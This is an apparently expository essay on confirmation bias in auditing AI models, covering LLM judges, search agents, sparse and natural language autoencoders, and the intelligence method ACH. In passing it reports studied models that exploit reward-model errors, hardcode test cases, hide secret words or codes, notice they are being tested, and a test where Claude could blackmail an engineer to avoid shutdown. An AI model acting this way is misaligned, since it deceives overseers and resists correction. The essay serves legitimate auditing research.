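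It is debatable whether this is confirmation bias. The belief came from a supposed expert, so the judge may simply have deferred, and even an unbiased judge would give an expert's opinion some weight. The experiment may also overstate the problem, because the note always contradicted the judge's original verdict and was therefore false whenever the judge had been right. When the judge had been wrong, the note was true and sometimes led the judge to correct the verdict, but only about a third of these corrections came from better investigation.

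Brown and colleagues tried four remedies on Sonnet 4.6.

| Remedy | Correct verdicts overturned | Wrong verdicts corrected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% |
| One line warning the judge not to defer to earlier reviews | 5% | 12% |
| Advice distilled from the judge's past runs | 8% | 13% |
| Duty to cite evidence for every requirement | 16% | 19% |
| Second check of "fail" verdicts | 16% | 29% |

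The team stresses that the most effective remedies also removed most of the helpful corrections. How much this matters depends on how often the judge is right without a note. A judge that gets 80 out of 100 cases right on its own would lose 0.18 × 80 = 14.4 correct verdicts to contradicting notes and gain 0.30 × 20 = 6, a net loss of 8.4. With the warning, it would lose 4 and gain 2.4, a net loss of 1.6. The warning is clearly worth adding for this judge, but it would be less useful if the notes came from a reviewer who was usually right. It would probably also be less effective against other kinds of hint, because the team wrote it knowing which kind to expect.

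### Search agents that start from a wrong answer

When a search agent reaches the wrong answer, it may have failed to find the evidence against its starting assumption, found it but not read it, or read it and still not changed its answer. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (Xiao and Yu, 2026) measured each of these failures in ten models. The researchers created 1,000 small fictional worlds, each with 19–29 short documents, so that no model could know the answers from its training. In the confirmation bias experiment, an agent had to answer a question, such as who wrote a book of tables, using at most eight searches and document openings. In some trials, the user added a wrong guess and asked the agent to check it.

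The next table gives the effect of the wrong guess in percentage points. Counter-evidence means documents that support the right answer.

| Model | Loss of accuracy | Drop in finding counter-evidence | Drop in opening it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 55.5 | 55.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 41.0 | 42.5 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 9.5 | 32.5 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 0.5 | 7.0 |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
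| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 showed no detectable loss. The two GPT models mostly failed to find the counter-evidence, while Qwen found most of it but often didn't open it. Three other models opened it about as often as before, or slightly less often, but gave more wrong answers. The tenth model, Claude Fable 5, had too many missing responses to assess.

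The eight-step limit doesn't explain these losses, because it was the same with and without the guess. Chance doesn't explain them either, because the losses are large and most of the comparisons cover 200 worlds. But the crude search tool may explain part of the GPT results. It matches keywords, so an agent that searches for the name it wants to check gets back documents containing that name. A person who searched for "Maren Corvane" to test whether Corvane was the author would have the same problem, even if they were trying to disprove the guess.

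The agents may also have treated the user's hypothesis as reliable or tended to agree with the user. When they stated their own hypothesis before searching, the effects were smaller and less consistent. This suggests some of the loss came from deferring to the user, although the agents' own hypotheses also differed in content from the user's and were sometimes right.

The user's wrong guess misled Claude Haiku 4.5, the model behind the AuditBench agent, among other models. Haiku 4.5 adopted the wrong answer in about 18% of trials even when it had opened counter-evidence. The AuditBench agents may therefore have been more suggestible than a newer model would be.

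But a model that resists one kind of influence can still be swayed by another. Sonnet 4.6 resisted the user's tentative guess here, yet in the judging experiment a confident note from a supposed expert overturned 18% of its correct verdicts. Opus 5 also resisted the guess, but it adopted the wrong answer 26 percentage points more often when a document supporting that answer came first in the search results instead of second.

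Earlier work can also keep an agent on an unproductive approach. In another experiment, Xiao and Yu gave agents a record of ten dead-end searches, then measured how often the agents switched to a more productive approach. Qwen switched in every trial without a record, in 87% of trials with an equally long record of neutral searches, and in only 23.5% with the dead-end record. The length of the record therefore explains only a small part of the drop. Seven other models showed the same effect, but it was much weaker, at 4–17 percentage points. Describing the failed searches as the agent's own rather than someone else's made no detectable difference, so the agents probably weren't defending their own work.

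Xiao and Yu also tried two instructions to counter the wrong guess. The first was to search for evidence against the leading hypothesis. With it, Qwen opened counter-evidence more often and its accuracy rose by 23 points. GLM-5's accuracy rose by 30 points even though it opened hardly any more counter-evidence, so it must have made better use of what it read. MiniMax's rate of opening counter-evidence rose by 7 points, but its accuracy fell by 10.5 points. The second instruction, to open at least one source for each candidate answer, barely changed Qwen's accuracy. An auditor who follows a rule to look at both sides may therefore collect the right evidence and still draw the wrong conclusion from it.

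## Does the problem go away if the method supplies its own vocabulary?

The AuditBench agents that reported sycophancy after reading about growing enthusiasm fitted the evidence to a concept they already had. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and natural language autoencoders (NLAs) describe activations without needing a concept from the auditor, so they can sometimes give her a word she lacks. But people still decide what these tools learn from, where to apply them and how to read the output.

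### How SAE features get their labels

An SAE processes an activation x in three steps.

1. The encoder turns x into a much longer list z, with one number for each feature in the dictionary.
2. In a common version, the SAE keeps only the k largest numbers in z and sets the rest to zero.
3. The decoder multiplies each remaining number by the direction d of its feature and adds up the results, plus a constant vector b:

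   x̂ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

Training adjusts the encoder and the directions to bring x̂ as close to x as possible. This objective doesn't require a feature to mean anything to a person, so the labels come later, usually from a language model that compares texts on which the feature is very active with texts on which it isn't.

The choice of texts affects a feature's label. A vague label may be enough to separate the texts that activate the feature most strongly from random ones, while a very specific label misses texts that activate it moderately. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) say in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* that there is no consensus on how best to label features. Šekrst and Geld say that a label can predict a feature's activity well even if it describes only a correlate of what the feature responds to.

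An SAE can also merge two concepts before anyone labels them. Some SAEs limit the number of active features by penalising the sum of their strengths. Suppose flattery and enthusiasm have directions f and e, both of length 1 and at right angles, and every text in the training data that has one has the other, so that x = f + e. Two separate features and one merged feature can both rebuild x perfectly, but the penalties differ:

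separate features: 1 + 1 = 2

one merged feature: √2 ≈ 1.41

Training therefore favours the merged feature. The flattery auditor made the same mistake when she collected flattering examples that were nearly all enthusiastic. SAE training introduces the error automatically if the training data also contains little unenthusiastic flattery.

The training data also determines whether a rare concept gets a feature. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained an SAE on general text and used it to audit the model that exploits errors in reward models. The SAE had a feature for chocolate in recipes, one of the model's odd habits, but none for the idea that these habits exploit known errors. In earlier research on the same model, agents succeeded when the SAE's training data included the invented documents about those errors and failed when it didn't.

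### Known and unknown concepts

Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are better suited to discovering unknown concepts than to working with known ones. In two large comparisons, simpler methods beat SAEs at detecting concepts that researchers had named beforehand. One used 113 classification tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player, and the other used a list of 500 concepts. SAEs probably did worse because they lose some information when they rebuild an activation, while a probe on the original activation can use all of it.

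SAEs have done better when researchers used them to find concepts than when researchers chose the concepts in advance. One study looked for concepts that predict how much readers engage with news headlines. The SAE produced more statistically significant hypotheses than the alternatives, and human raters found them more helpful. Another study used a close relative of SAEs to trace how a Claude model completes a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". A "rabbit" feature was active before the model began the second line, which suggests that the model had planned the rhyme. Errors matter less when searching for concepts because researchers can test each candidate afterwards. The ICML 2026 version of the paper makes the same argument, but its title no longer advises against using SAEs on known concepts.

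Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind drew a more pessimistic conclusion from their own negative results. They trained probes to detect harmful requests and tested them on unfamiliar jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safety training. Ordinary probes were nearly perfect, while probes on a few SAE features generalized less well. The team had expected the opposite, because ordinary probes can pick up incidental patterns. This result and similar failures elsewhere persuaded the team to give SAE research a lower priority.

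Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, objected that this experiment doesn't test whether SAEs find the right concepts, because even a perfect SAE, with a clear feature for every concept in the model, might not produce better detectors than an ordinary probe. A member of the team replied that the gap still suggests a failure, either because the model has no single concept of harmful intent or because the SAE learned it badly.

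A reader of the exchange raised another possibility, which matters more to an auditor. The SAE may have found the model's own concept, "schmarmful" intent, which matches the human one in almost every case. A probe fitted to human labels would then do better on a test with human labels, even though the SAE feature described the model more accurately. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

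Both sides accept that SAEs can suggest hypotheses. The DeepMind team used one to discover that its harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets, though the team thinks it could have found this without an SAE. The two sides still disagree about whether SAEs suggest better hypotheses than tools that require fewer resources.

### SAEs in AuditBench

AuditBench offers a direct comparison, because its agents had to find behaviours that nobody had named for them. The SAE tool showed an agent which features were active on 50 fixed prompts, using labels the company Goodfire had published with its SAE. To reduce noise, Sheshadri and colleagues had a language model discard purely syntactic features, and then every token whose active features had no common theme. The second filter probably makes the output easier to read, but it could remove a concept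 that doesn't form a theme the filtering model recognises.

The tool gave little benefit on any type of target model. It did help with one model that had learned to be sceptical of AI regulation when discussing specific laws. The SAE showed features related to AI governance and criticism of government, which led agents to ask about AI policy.

| Tool, in addition to chat | Runs that found the opposition to AI regulation, out of 16 |
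|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| SAE | 8 |
| Activation oracle | 14 |
| Varied openings that the target had to continue as its own reply | 15 |
| Varied raw text for the target to continue | 15 |

Chance would rarely produce an improvement from 1 to 8 in a single comparison, but the benchmark has 56 models, and Sheshadri and colleagues chose this model to illustrate a success. The SAE's output at least shows how it helped. The bottom two tools did even better and needed no access to activations.

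Agents sometimes failed to use a good hint. For a model that cheats on impossible coding problems by hardcoding the test cases, the SAE showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests. Agents responded by asking generic questions about puzzles and code. The feature labels were close to the hidden behaviour, but the agents still had to infer the behaviour from them.

These results suggest that a list of features the auditor didn't specify helps modestly, and that simpler tools can be better at finding the unexpected. They don't refute Peng and colleagues, because AuditBench tested one SAE at one layer with one set of prompts.

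### How a natural language autoencoder works

An NLA replaces the SAE's dictionary with ordinary English. It consists of two language models, both adapted from the target:

1. The verbalizer receives an activation h in place of a word and writes four or five short passages about it.
2. The reconstructor receives only this text and produces an activation ĥ.

Training adjusts both models to reduce the average squared distance between h and ĥ. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

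FVE = 1 − (average ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing h̄ gives an FVE of 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. The NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8, so their squared error was 20–40% of the error from always guessing h̄.

The strongest argument for leaving out the question is the case of an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that answered English prompts in Russian. The references to Russian began before the user mentioned vodka, the only plausible cue, and the model still answered in Russian when the team changed "vodka" to "champagne". The team also found early references to the eventual language in conversations that ended in Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish, and hardly any references to other foreign languages.

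This led the researchers to suspect that someone had translated foreign prompts into English for the training data but left the answers untranslated, so that the model learned to guess a user's "real" language. They searched the data and found such examples. They find it hard to imagine a question to an activation oracle that would have led them to this discovery. This may be a little too strong, since an auditor who saw Russian answers might well have asked whether the model took the user for a Russian speaker. But she would have had less reason to ask about the words before "vodka", and it was the early references that led the researchers to the training data.

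The NLA also helped with the model that exploits errors in reward models, though most runs still failed. Anthropic reports that, without access to the training data, agents with an NLA found the hidden motivation 12–15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for agents with other interpretability tools.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested more directly whether explanations from natural language autoencoders (NLAs) contain information that asking the model wouldn't reveal. They asked the open model Qwen3-8B to identify an essay writer's native language, a blogger's age group and a book's period, wording each question 32 ways. Under almost every wording, Qwen was more accurate when it read NLA explanations of four to eight of its own activations than when it read the text itself. The larger Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the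 text alone, so an auditor with a strong model may not need an NLA for such facts.

### Where the choice of words comes back

The reconstruction objective doesn't require readable text. In some early experiments, the explanations turned into gibberish while the FVE kept rising. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore give the NLA a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and describes what a language model must be thinking about at the end of each. The verbalizer then learns to write these descriptions from activations, and later training penalizes it for moving far from this style.

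The researchers' prompt to Opus 4.5 includes suggestions of what to mention, such as genre, tone, unfinished grammar and the direction of an argument. They acknowledge that this prompt "leads the witness" and introduces unknown biases. An NLA's vocabulary therefore begins as one model's guesses, guided by the researchers' suggestions, about another model's thoughts.

*How robust are natural language autoencoders* tests how much those guesses matter by changing them. In experiments on a small Qwen model, the NLAs were fairly robust to irrelevant statements and to the general sentiment of the guesses. But when the warm start consisted entirely of implausible statements, the finished NLA rebuilt activations almost as well as a normal one, even though 99.3% of its statements were implausible. A high FVE is therefore weak evidence that an NLA's explanations are right. Real warm starts use plausible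 guesses, so this result doesn't mean that ordinary explanations are mostly wrong.

The choice of layer matters too. To audit the reward-model exploiter, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a layer just before the model's midpoint, where earlier research had found a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs at a layer two thirds of the way through often mentioned particular habits but never reward models. The 12–15% success rate therefore depended partly on knowing where to look, and an auditor with an unfamiliar model wouldn't know that.

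Bazzani and Mossing found the same sensitivity in Qwen models that hide a secret word. For six of the words, including "snow" and "moon", their NLA revealed the secret more reliably from an early layer than from the later layer they had trained it on. They then built an NLA that reads 28 layers at once. It was better at finding these words and roughly matched or beat the original on the other tests, so auditors can avoid much of the choice of layer by using some extra computation.

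Auditors still have to decide when to stop training. Scores on every test improved during the first 100 rounds. After that, the NLA got better at revealing secret words but worse at revealing the period of a book or the method behind a mathematical answer, even though reconstruction kept improving. An auditor who picks the version with the best reconstruction, measured by FVE, may therefore lose the information she needs.

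Finally, the auditor still has to select passages, because an NLA writes up to about 500 tokens for each activation, which makes it impractical to cover more than around 10,000 tokens of a transcript. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading for themes and giving more weight to claims that recur at several tokens. In their own checks, themes were more often accurate than details, and recurring claims were more often true.

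However, repetition doesn't help an auditor choose between two readings of the same theme. Suppose "warm praise" appears in the explanations for 30 tokens of a gushing reply. An auditor who suspects flattery and a colleague who suspects enthusiasm can each count this as 30 confirmations.

### From free text to "evaluation awareness"

The measure of evaluation awareness can depend heavily on how explanations are turned into a number. For each transcript, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses and had a language model grade the NLA's explanation of each one. They counted the whole transcript as "aware" if at least one of the 50 explanations referred to a test.

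This rule makes the result very sensitive to grading errors. If the grader wrongly flags a share q of explanations, and its errors are independent, the share of transcripts it wrongly flags is:

1 − (1 − q)⁵⁰

With q = 3%, this comes to 78%. The grader's 97% agreement with two researchers would not by itself rule out such a rate. The results from real use are more reassuring, since the measure flagged 2 of 50 transcripts (4%) from Anthropic staff coding with Claude, which corresponds to a q of only about 0.08%.

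The team treats 4% as an approximate noise floor, but this estimate rests on only two cases, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 14%. Both flagged conversations were about designing evaluations but weren't tests themselves, so the grader had flagged them for their topic. The measure flagged less than 1% of ordinary chats with Claude, which suggests that false alarms are usually rare.

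Since nobody can observe whether a model believes that it is being tested, the researchers made three changes that should affect such a belief:

- They compared tests with real use. The measure exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of these Claude never mentioned being tested. It reached 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark.
- They took the difference between activations on a prompt that announces a test and on a similar prompt that doesn't, and added or subtracted this vector while Claude answered. On all six evaluations they tried, adding it raised the measure and subtracting it lowered it.
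- They made the prompts of 11 evaluations more realistic, though several of the resulting drops in the measure were small enough to be chance.

The first and last of these are most clearly open to Šekrst and Geld's objection that a state which only tracked artificial prompts would have changed in the same way. The second is harder to explain through formatting, because the evaluation prompts stayed the same. But the added vector came from a prompt about testing, so it may just have put the topic of testing into the activations, where the NLA then detected it. That would confirm that the NLA can read the topic, but it wouldn't show that the model believes anything.

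In the blackmail test, where Claude can blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, the measure failed a check against known cases. Claude wrote that it suspected a test in more transcripts than the measure flagged. One reason is that a sample of 50 random tokens can easily miss a short remark in a long answer. But the explanations didn't mention a test even right next to the remark. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend the measure only for comparing evaluations or conditions. The 16% figure is not the share of cases in which the model knew it was being tested.

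### False claims and missing information

NLA explanations often contain confabulations. For a text about Korean royal records, one explanation named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. An auditor can catch such errors by checking the text, but she can't check claims about what the model was thinking this way. The rate of false claims about the text stayed roughly flat during training, even as reconstruction improved.

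Šekrst and Geld argue that reconstruction tests only whether an explanation identifies an activation. For example, an explanation might read "this state responds to 'sorry' and 'unfortunately', and the model is deciding to soften bad news". The first half alone may be enough to rebuild the activation. If so, replacing the second half with "the model is estimating the reader's social class" would change the score only to the extent that the new words shifted the reconstruction.

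Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, measured how much individual claims affect the reconstruction. He replaced each of 1,517 specific claims in the explanations of a published NLA for a Qwen model with a false alternative and reran the reconstructor. Only about 2% of the changes made the reconstruction noticeably worse. This is a lower bound, because the same kind of test detected a topic known to be in the activations only 28% of the time, but a rough correction (0.02 / 0.28) still gives only about 7%. Paraphrasing an explanation did little harm, while masking its content words ruined the reconstruction, so reconstruction quality seems to depend on the explanation's gist.

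Dingeto also found private codes in a small artificial setting where he knew every true answer. The verbalizer used false words that its own reconstructor had learned to interpret, but a separately trained reconstructor couldn't use them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes in their much larger NLAs and found little sign of any. Shuffling the explanations, paraphrasing them or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly.

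Auditors can test some claims by intervening. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout an explanation of the couplet, along with related words, and turned both versions into activations. When they added the difference to the model's own activation, the second line ended in "mouse" or "house" about half the time. This is good evidence that the activation influences the rhyme. Such tests work best when the auditor already has a specific claim and knows what behaviour should follow from it. That behaviour is harder to specify for a claim like "the model wants to please the user".

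Rewarding true claims directly can make explanations vague. Bazzani and Mossing added a language model that rewarded claims it could verify from the text and penalised false ones. This made the explanations substantially more accurate when used for the last 50 rounds of training, but vague and full of hedges when used throughout. Vague text is less likely to contain factual errors, but it leaves more for the reader to fill in, which is where an auditor's expectations have the most influence.

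An NLA's text may omit some information. If flattery accounted for 1% of the variance in a model's activations, an NLA could leave it out and lose only about 0.01 of its FVE. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also suspect that models may encode some things they can't express in words. For instance, a model with a hidden trigger may be unable to name the trigger even though other methods can detect it. They call this concern speculative and saw no sign of it in their audits, but those audits relied mainly on NLAs and would have had difficulty detecting anything the NLAs left out.

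### New words for machine concepts

The problem may be using familiar words at all. Hewitt and colleagues propose new names, such as "sentiment" with a subscript M, to guard against confirmation bias. They argue that researchers want to find human-like concepts in models, and that a familiar label makes it too easy to believe they have found them.

Their experiments show that a model can learn a new word, but they don't test whether the word makes researchers less biased. The team added words to the vocabulary of Google's Gemma model, training only the numbers that represent each word. One was meant to make Gemma's answers more varied. To test it, the team had Gemma guess a number from 1 to 9, where random guessing would find the right one within ten tries 69% of the time. Without the new word, Gemma nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so even 100 tries succeeded only about 20% of the time. With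 the word in the prompt, the success rate rose sharply.

The team trained another word to stand for answers that Gemma rates highly, using pairs of answers that Gemma had scored high and low. When a prompt used the word to ask for an "extremely" good answer, Gemma scored the results 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 when the prompt asked for the opposite. To explain what the word meant, the researchers read an answer and described it as effusive, with rich language. They had to use existing words for this, and another reader might have chosen different ones.

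The same would happen in the flattery audit. Suppose the auditor calls her direction "flattery_M". When she sees the subscript, she may remember to check how the direction differs from flattery, which she failed to do before. But she would still have built it from the same examples, and she would have no new reason to try replies about prime numbers. She also has to tell an overseer whether the assistant flatters users, and "it has more flattery_M" doesn't answer that.

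A new word is therefore useful as a label for a feature that auditors are still investigating. Researchers could test whether it also makes auditors more likely to look for cases where the familiar name fails. They would show two groups the same feature, one under the familiar name and the other under an invented one, and count how many auditors in each group look for such cases.

### Training the model so that explanations can be checked

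Dingeto proposes changing the target model instead of the tool that reads it. During training, the developer attaches simple detectors to one of the model's layers and adds their errors to the usual objective:

total loss = language loss + w × detector loss

The weight w determines how much the detectors count. This pushes the model to keep designated content in a form a probe can read. After training, an auditor fits a new probe and uses it to check what the verbalizer writes.

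In the artificial setting, new probes could read all the designated content, new verbalizers stated it almost perfectly, and the private codes disappeared. The results were weaker on Pythia-160M, a small language model. When the verbalizer named words from the text, it was right about 45% of the time, compared with 6% without the special training. The probe was more useful than the verbalizer, ranking true claims above false ones with an AUROC of 0.96, up from 0.82. When Dingeto replaced true words with the false ones that best preserved the reconstruction score, the probe still reached 0.95, while the probe on the ordinary model fell to chance.

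The method shows what a model stores but not whether the model uses it, and altering the layer in question barely affected the model's behaviour. When training continued without the detectors, the content became harder to read within a few hundred steps. A company retraining its assistant would have to keep the detectors running, or the check could fail on the version it wanted to audit.

The method also covers only what the developer designates in advance. For words that Dingeto had not designated, the probe's AUROC was 0.66 with the special training and 0.70 without it. To protect against flattery, a developer would have to designate it before training and supply labelled examples. If all the flattering examples were also enthusiastic, the model would learn to keep a mixture of flattery and enthusiasm readable, and the probe's results would be mislabelled as flattery.

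## Does Analysis of Competing Hypotheses protect intelligence analysts from confirmation bias?

Whatever tool an auditor uses, she still has to decide which explanation best fits the results. Intelligence analysts make similar judgments, such as whether a country is building a weapon, from incomplete evidence that fits several explanations. To protect them from confirmation bias, their agencies adopted a written procedure called Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), in which an analyst checks every item of evidence against every explanation on a list. The trials so far give little reason to think it works.

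### Why agencies adopted it

Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, described Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) in a chapter of his 1999 book *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*. He believed that analysts often accept a conclusion mainly because they have found evidence for it, and don't change their minds enough when this evidence turns out to be unreliable. But evidence for one explanation may fit others equally well. Gushing replies, for example, fit both flattery and enthusiasm. Heuer therefore wanted analysts to compare the explanations and look for evidence against each. He called ACH a "surprisingly effective, proven process" and recommended it especially for controversial issues, because it leaves a record of what the analysts considered.

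Structured techniques such as ACH were at first optional for analysts. In 2004 the US Congress made them compulsory in intelligence work, and Britain introduced similar reforms. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, trace these changes to the attacks of September 11, 2001 and the 2003 invasion of Iraq, both of which reviewers blamed partly on intelligence failures. A 2009 US government handbook praises ACH as highly effective for large amounts of data but cites no evidence.

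Confirmation bias is a popular explanation for the mistaken estimate that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, the usual example of an error ACH should prevent. In *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, Cheikes, Brown and colleagues (2004) mention a Senate report on such failures as anecdotal evidence of the bias. They add in a footnote that reading the failures this way may itself be an instance of confirmation bias.

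### The eight steps

In *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) tested a recent, eight-step version of the method.

1. She lists all the possible hypotheses, worded so that only one can be true.
2. She lists the relevant evidence, including her assumptions and anything she would expect to see but doesn't.
3. She draws a matrix with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each item of evidence. Working row by row, she marks whether the item is consistent with each hypothesis, inconsistent with it or not applicable. A double mark means that the item is especially compelling.
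4. She deletes the rows that don't help to tell the hypotheses apart, and considers whether to add or combine hypotheses.
5. She counts the inconsistent marks in each column. The hypothesis with the fewest is tentatively the most likely.
6. She checks whether the conclusion would change if a few critical items were wrong or had another meaning.
7. She reports how likely each hypothesis is and why she rejected the others.
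8. She lists future events that would support or undermine the conclusion.

Steps 3 and 4 should counter biased interpretation, because the analyst who notes that an item of evidence fits her favourite hypothesis must also ask whether it fits the rivals. Step 5 goes further by giving no weight to consistent evidence, however much of it there is.

### Four tribes and a captured man

Dhami and colleagues tested ACH on 50 analysts in training at a British intelligence organisation, who had 14 months of experience on average. A randomly chosen half took a half-day course in ACH and then had to use it on a task. The other half did the same task however they liked and took the course afterwards.

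In the task, a government has captured a randomly chosen man and wants to know which of four tribes he belongs to. The Acanda make up 5% of the population, the Bango 20%, the Conda 30% and the Dengo 45%. The man was given a truth serum, so the analysts can rely on everything he has said about himself. They also know how common each of 12 traits is in each tribe. The next table gives the chance that a member of each tribe would match the man.

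| The man | Acanda | Bango | Conda | Dengo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is under 40 | 10% | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| uses social media | 75% | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| speaks Zebin | 50% | 75% | 50% | 25% |
| has a job | 25% | 25% | 10% | 10% |
| doesn't practise a religion | 10% | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| doesn't come from a large family | 75% | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| didn't stay in school until 16 | 50% | 75% | 50% | 25% |
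| doesn't have high social status | 25% | 25% | 10% | 10% |
| speaks Zimban | 75% | 25% | 75% | 25% |
| has no political affiliation | 25% | 75% | 25% | 75% |
| wears traditional clothing | 75% | 50% | 60% | 40% |
| doesn't have fair skin | 75% | 50% | 60% | 40% |

To apply Bayes' rule, an analyst multiplies each tribe's share of the population by the 12 numbers in its column, then divides by the total for all four tribes. In millionths, the products are 0.46 for the Acanda, 0.82 for the Bango, 2.56 for the Conda and 1.71 for the Dengo, so:

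P(Conda) = 2.56 / (0.46 + 0.82 + 2.56 + 1.71) ≈ 46%

The Dengo come second with 31%, followed by the Bango with 15% and the Acanda with 8%. This calculation assumes that the traits are independent within each tribe. That assumption isn't stated in the task, but Dhami and colleagues found no sign that any analyst thought otherwise.

Nine of the 25 analysts who used ACH (36%) chose the Conda, as did 8 of the 24 others who gave an answer (33%). Guessing would give 25%. With so few people, the true difference could plausibly lie anywhere from 24 percentage points against the method to 29 points in its favour, so the trial can't rule out a moderate benefit or moderate harm.

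The analysts' notes show that 20 of the 25 ACH users considered how well each item of evidence separated the tribes, compared with 8 of the 25 others. But only 3 ACH users considered the tribes' shares of the population, compared with 13 of the others. Only 5 ACH users followed step 5, which is to rely only on evidence inconsistent with a hypothesis, while 19 added up the evidence for and against.

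Of the 20 untrained analysts whose reasoning the researchers could classify in this way, 16 also used both consistent and inconsistent evidence. Only 4 relied on consistent evidence alone, so ACH had little of this kind of bias to remove.

Mandel and colleagues asked the same 50 analysts for the probability of each tribe. The four probabilities should add up to 100%, but they came to 177% on average with ACH and 154% without it. The average error per tribe was 26 percentage points with ACH and 21 without, while random numbers would have been off by 33. Mandel and colleagues conclude that ACH can make assessments worse. I think this is too strong, because chance could easily explain both gaps.

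The same trial also found a clear benefit in how analysts judged evidence. They rated the usefulness of each of the 12 items, and Mandel and colleagues compared the ratings with how much each item improves the odds of naming the right tribe. The average correlation was 0.68 with ACH and 0.17 without it. But ACH users with better ratings didn't give noticeably more accurate probabilities, while analysts in the other group with better ratings did. ACH seems to have helped analysts recognise good evidence without helping them use it.

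### What counting leaves out

An analyst who followed step 5 exactly would have marked an item as inconsistent with a tribe whenever fewer than half of the tribe's members would match the man on that item.

| Tribe | Share of the population | Probability by Bayes' rule | Inconsistent items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acanda | 5% | 8% | 5 |
| Bango | 20% | 15% | 5 |
| Conda | 30% | 46% | 5 |
| Dengo | 45% | 31% | 7 |

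The count ranks the least and most likely tribes equally and puts the second most likely last. Giving double marks to matches of only 10% doesn't help, because three tribes then tie at 7 and the fourth scores 9. In practice, 20 of the 25 ACH users ranked at least two tribes equally, compared with 3 of the 16 non-users who ranked all four.

The count leaves out the tribes' shares of the population, which decide the answer in this task. If all four tribes were equally large, the Acanda would lead the Conda by 36% to 33%. The count would likewise leave out an overseer's knowledge that a fault is common in retrained models.

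Counting also loses most of the strength of the evidence. The man has a job, which is inconsistent with all four tribes by the 50% rule, so an analyst might delete that row in step 4 because it doesn't seem to separate the tribes. Yet an Acanda is 2.5 times as likely as a Conda to have a job, and the same goes for the man's social status. Deleting both rows discards a factor of 2.5² = 6.25 in favour of the Acanda over the Conda.

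Ignoring consistent evidence can even reverse a conclusion. Mandel and colleagues give an example with five items of evidence. Hypothesis A fits four of them very well and the fifth very badly. Hypothesis B fits one item fairly well and another fairly badly, and the other three are neutral. ACH favours B, because it has one inconsistent mark and A has two. To see what Bayes' rule would make of this, suppose that "very well" means 90%, "fairly well" 60%, neutral 50%, "fairly badly" 25% and "very badly" 10%. (These percentages are mine.) Then:

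A: 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 ≈ 0.066

B: 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.25 ≈ 0.019

If the two were equally likely beforehand, A is now about 3.5 times as likely as B.

Analysts who agree about the evidence can still reach different conclusions, because the method doesn't define when an item is "very inconsistent" with a hypothesis and should count double. Suppose five items count weakly against A, and three count somewhat more strongly against B. An analyst who readily gives double marks scores A at 5 and B at 6, and chooses A because its score is lower. A colleague who rarely gives them scores A at 5 and B at 3, and chooses B.

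Mandel and colleagues suspect that the rule comes from a misreading of the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that evidence can refute a universal claim but never prove it. One black swan refutes "all swans are white". But intelligence analysts mostly deal with particular claims, such as that Iran is developing a nuclear weapon, and a single piece of evidence rarely refutes those. The rule works well when inconsistent evidence is nearly impossible under a hypothesis, because one tiny probability then outweighs everything else in the product, but no trait in the tribe task was rarer than 10%.

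Finally, the count treats every row as separate evidence. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020) describes an earlier experiment in which two items were perfectly correlated, so the second added no information. People using ACH tended to count both, especially when the researchers made the overlap more obvious. The flattery auditor could fill twenty rows with the twenty replies her probe had ranked highest, even though they all came from the same ranking.

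### Trials on other tasks

ACH had a good reputation before anyone had tested it thoroughly. The Federation of American Scientists' *Rethinking Intelligence Analysis* (2006) reports that Robert Folker, an Air Force sergeant, compared it with less formal approaches and found significant advantages. Cheikes and colleagues describe the results of the same test as mixed, because ACH helped analysts solve only one of the two problems.

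Their own trial (republished as Lehner and colleagues, 2008) is the closest to Heuer's original concern, because participants formed an opinion before they saw most of the evidence. The 24 participants worked for a research corporation, and half had been intelligence analysts. They investigated the 1989 explosion on the battleship USS Iowa. The researchers offered three explanations: a crewman had rammed the gunpowder in too hard, friction had caused a spark, or the gun captain had planted a device. Participants read 60 items of evidence in four rounds and divided 100 points among the explanations after each round.

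The researchers then measured whether people who favoured an explanation rated later evidence as more supportive of it. A correlation of 0 would mean no bias.

| Participants | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| No experience as analysts | 0.19 (7 people) | 0.77 (5 people) |
| Experience as analysts | 0.30 (5 people) | 0.18 (7 people) |

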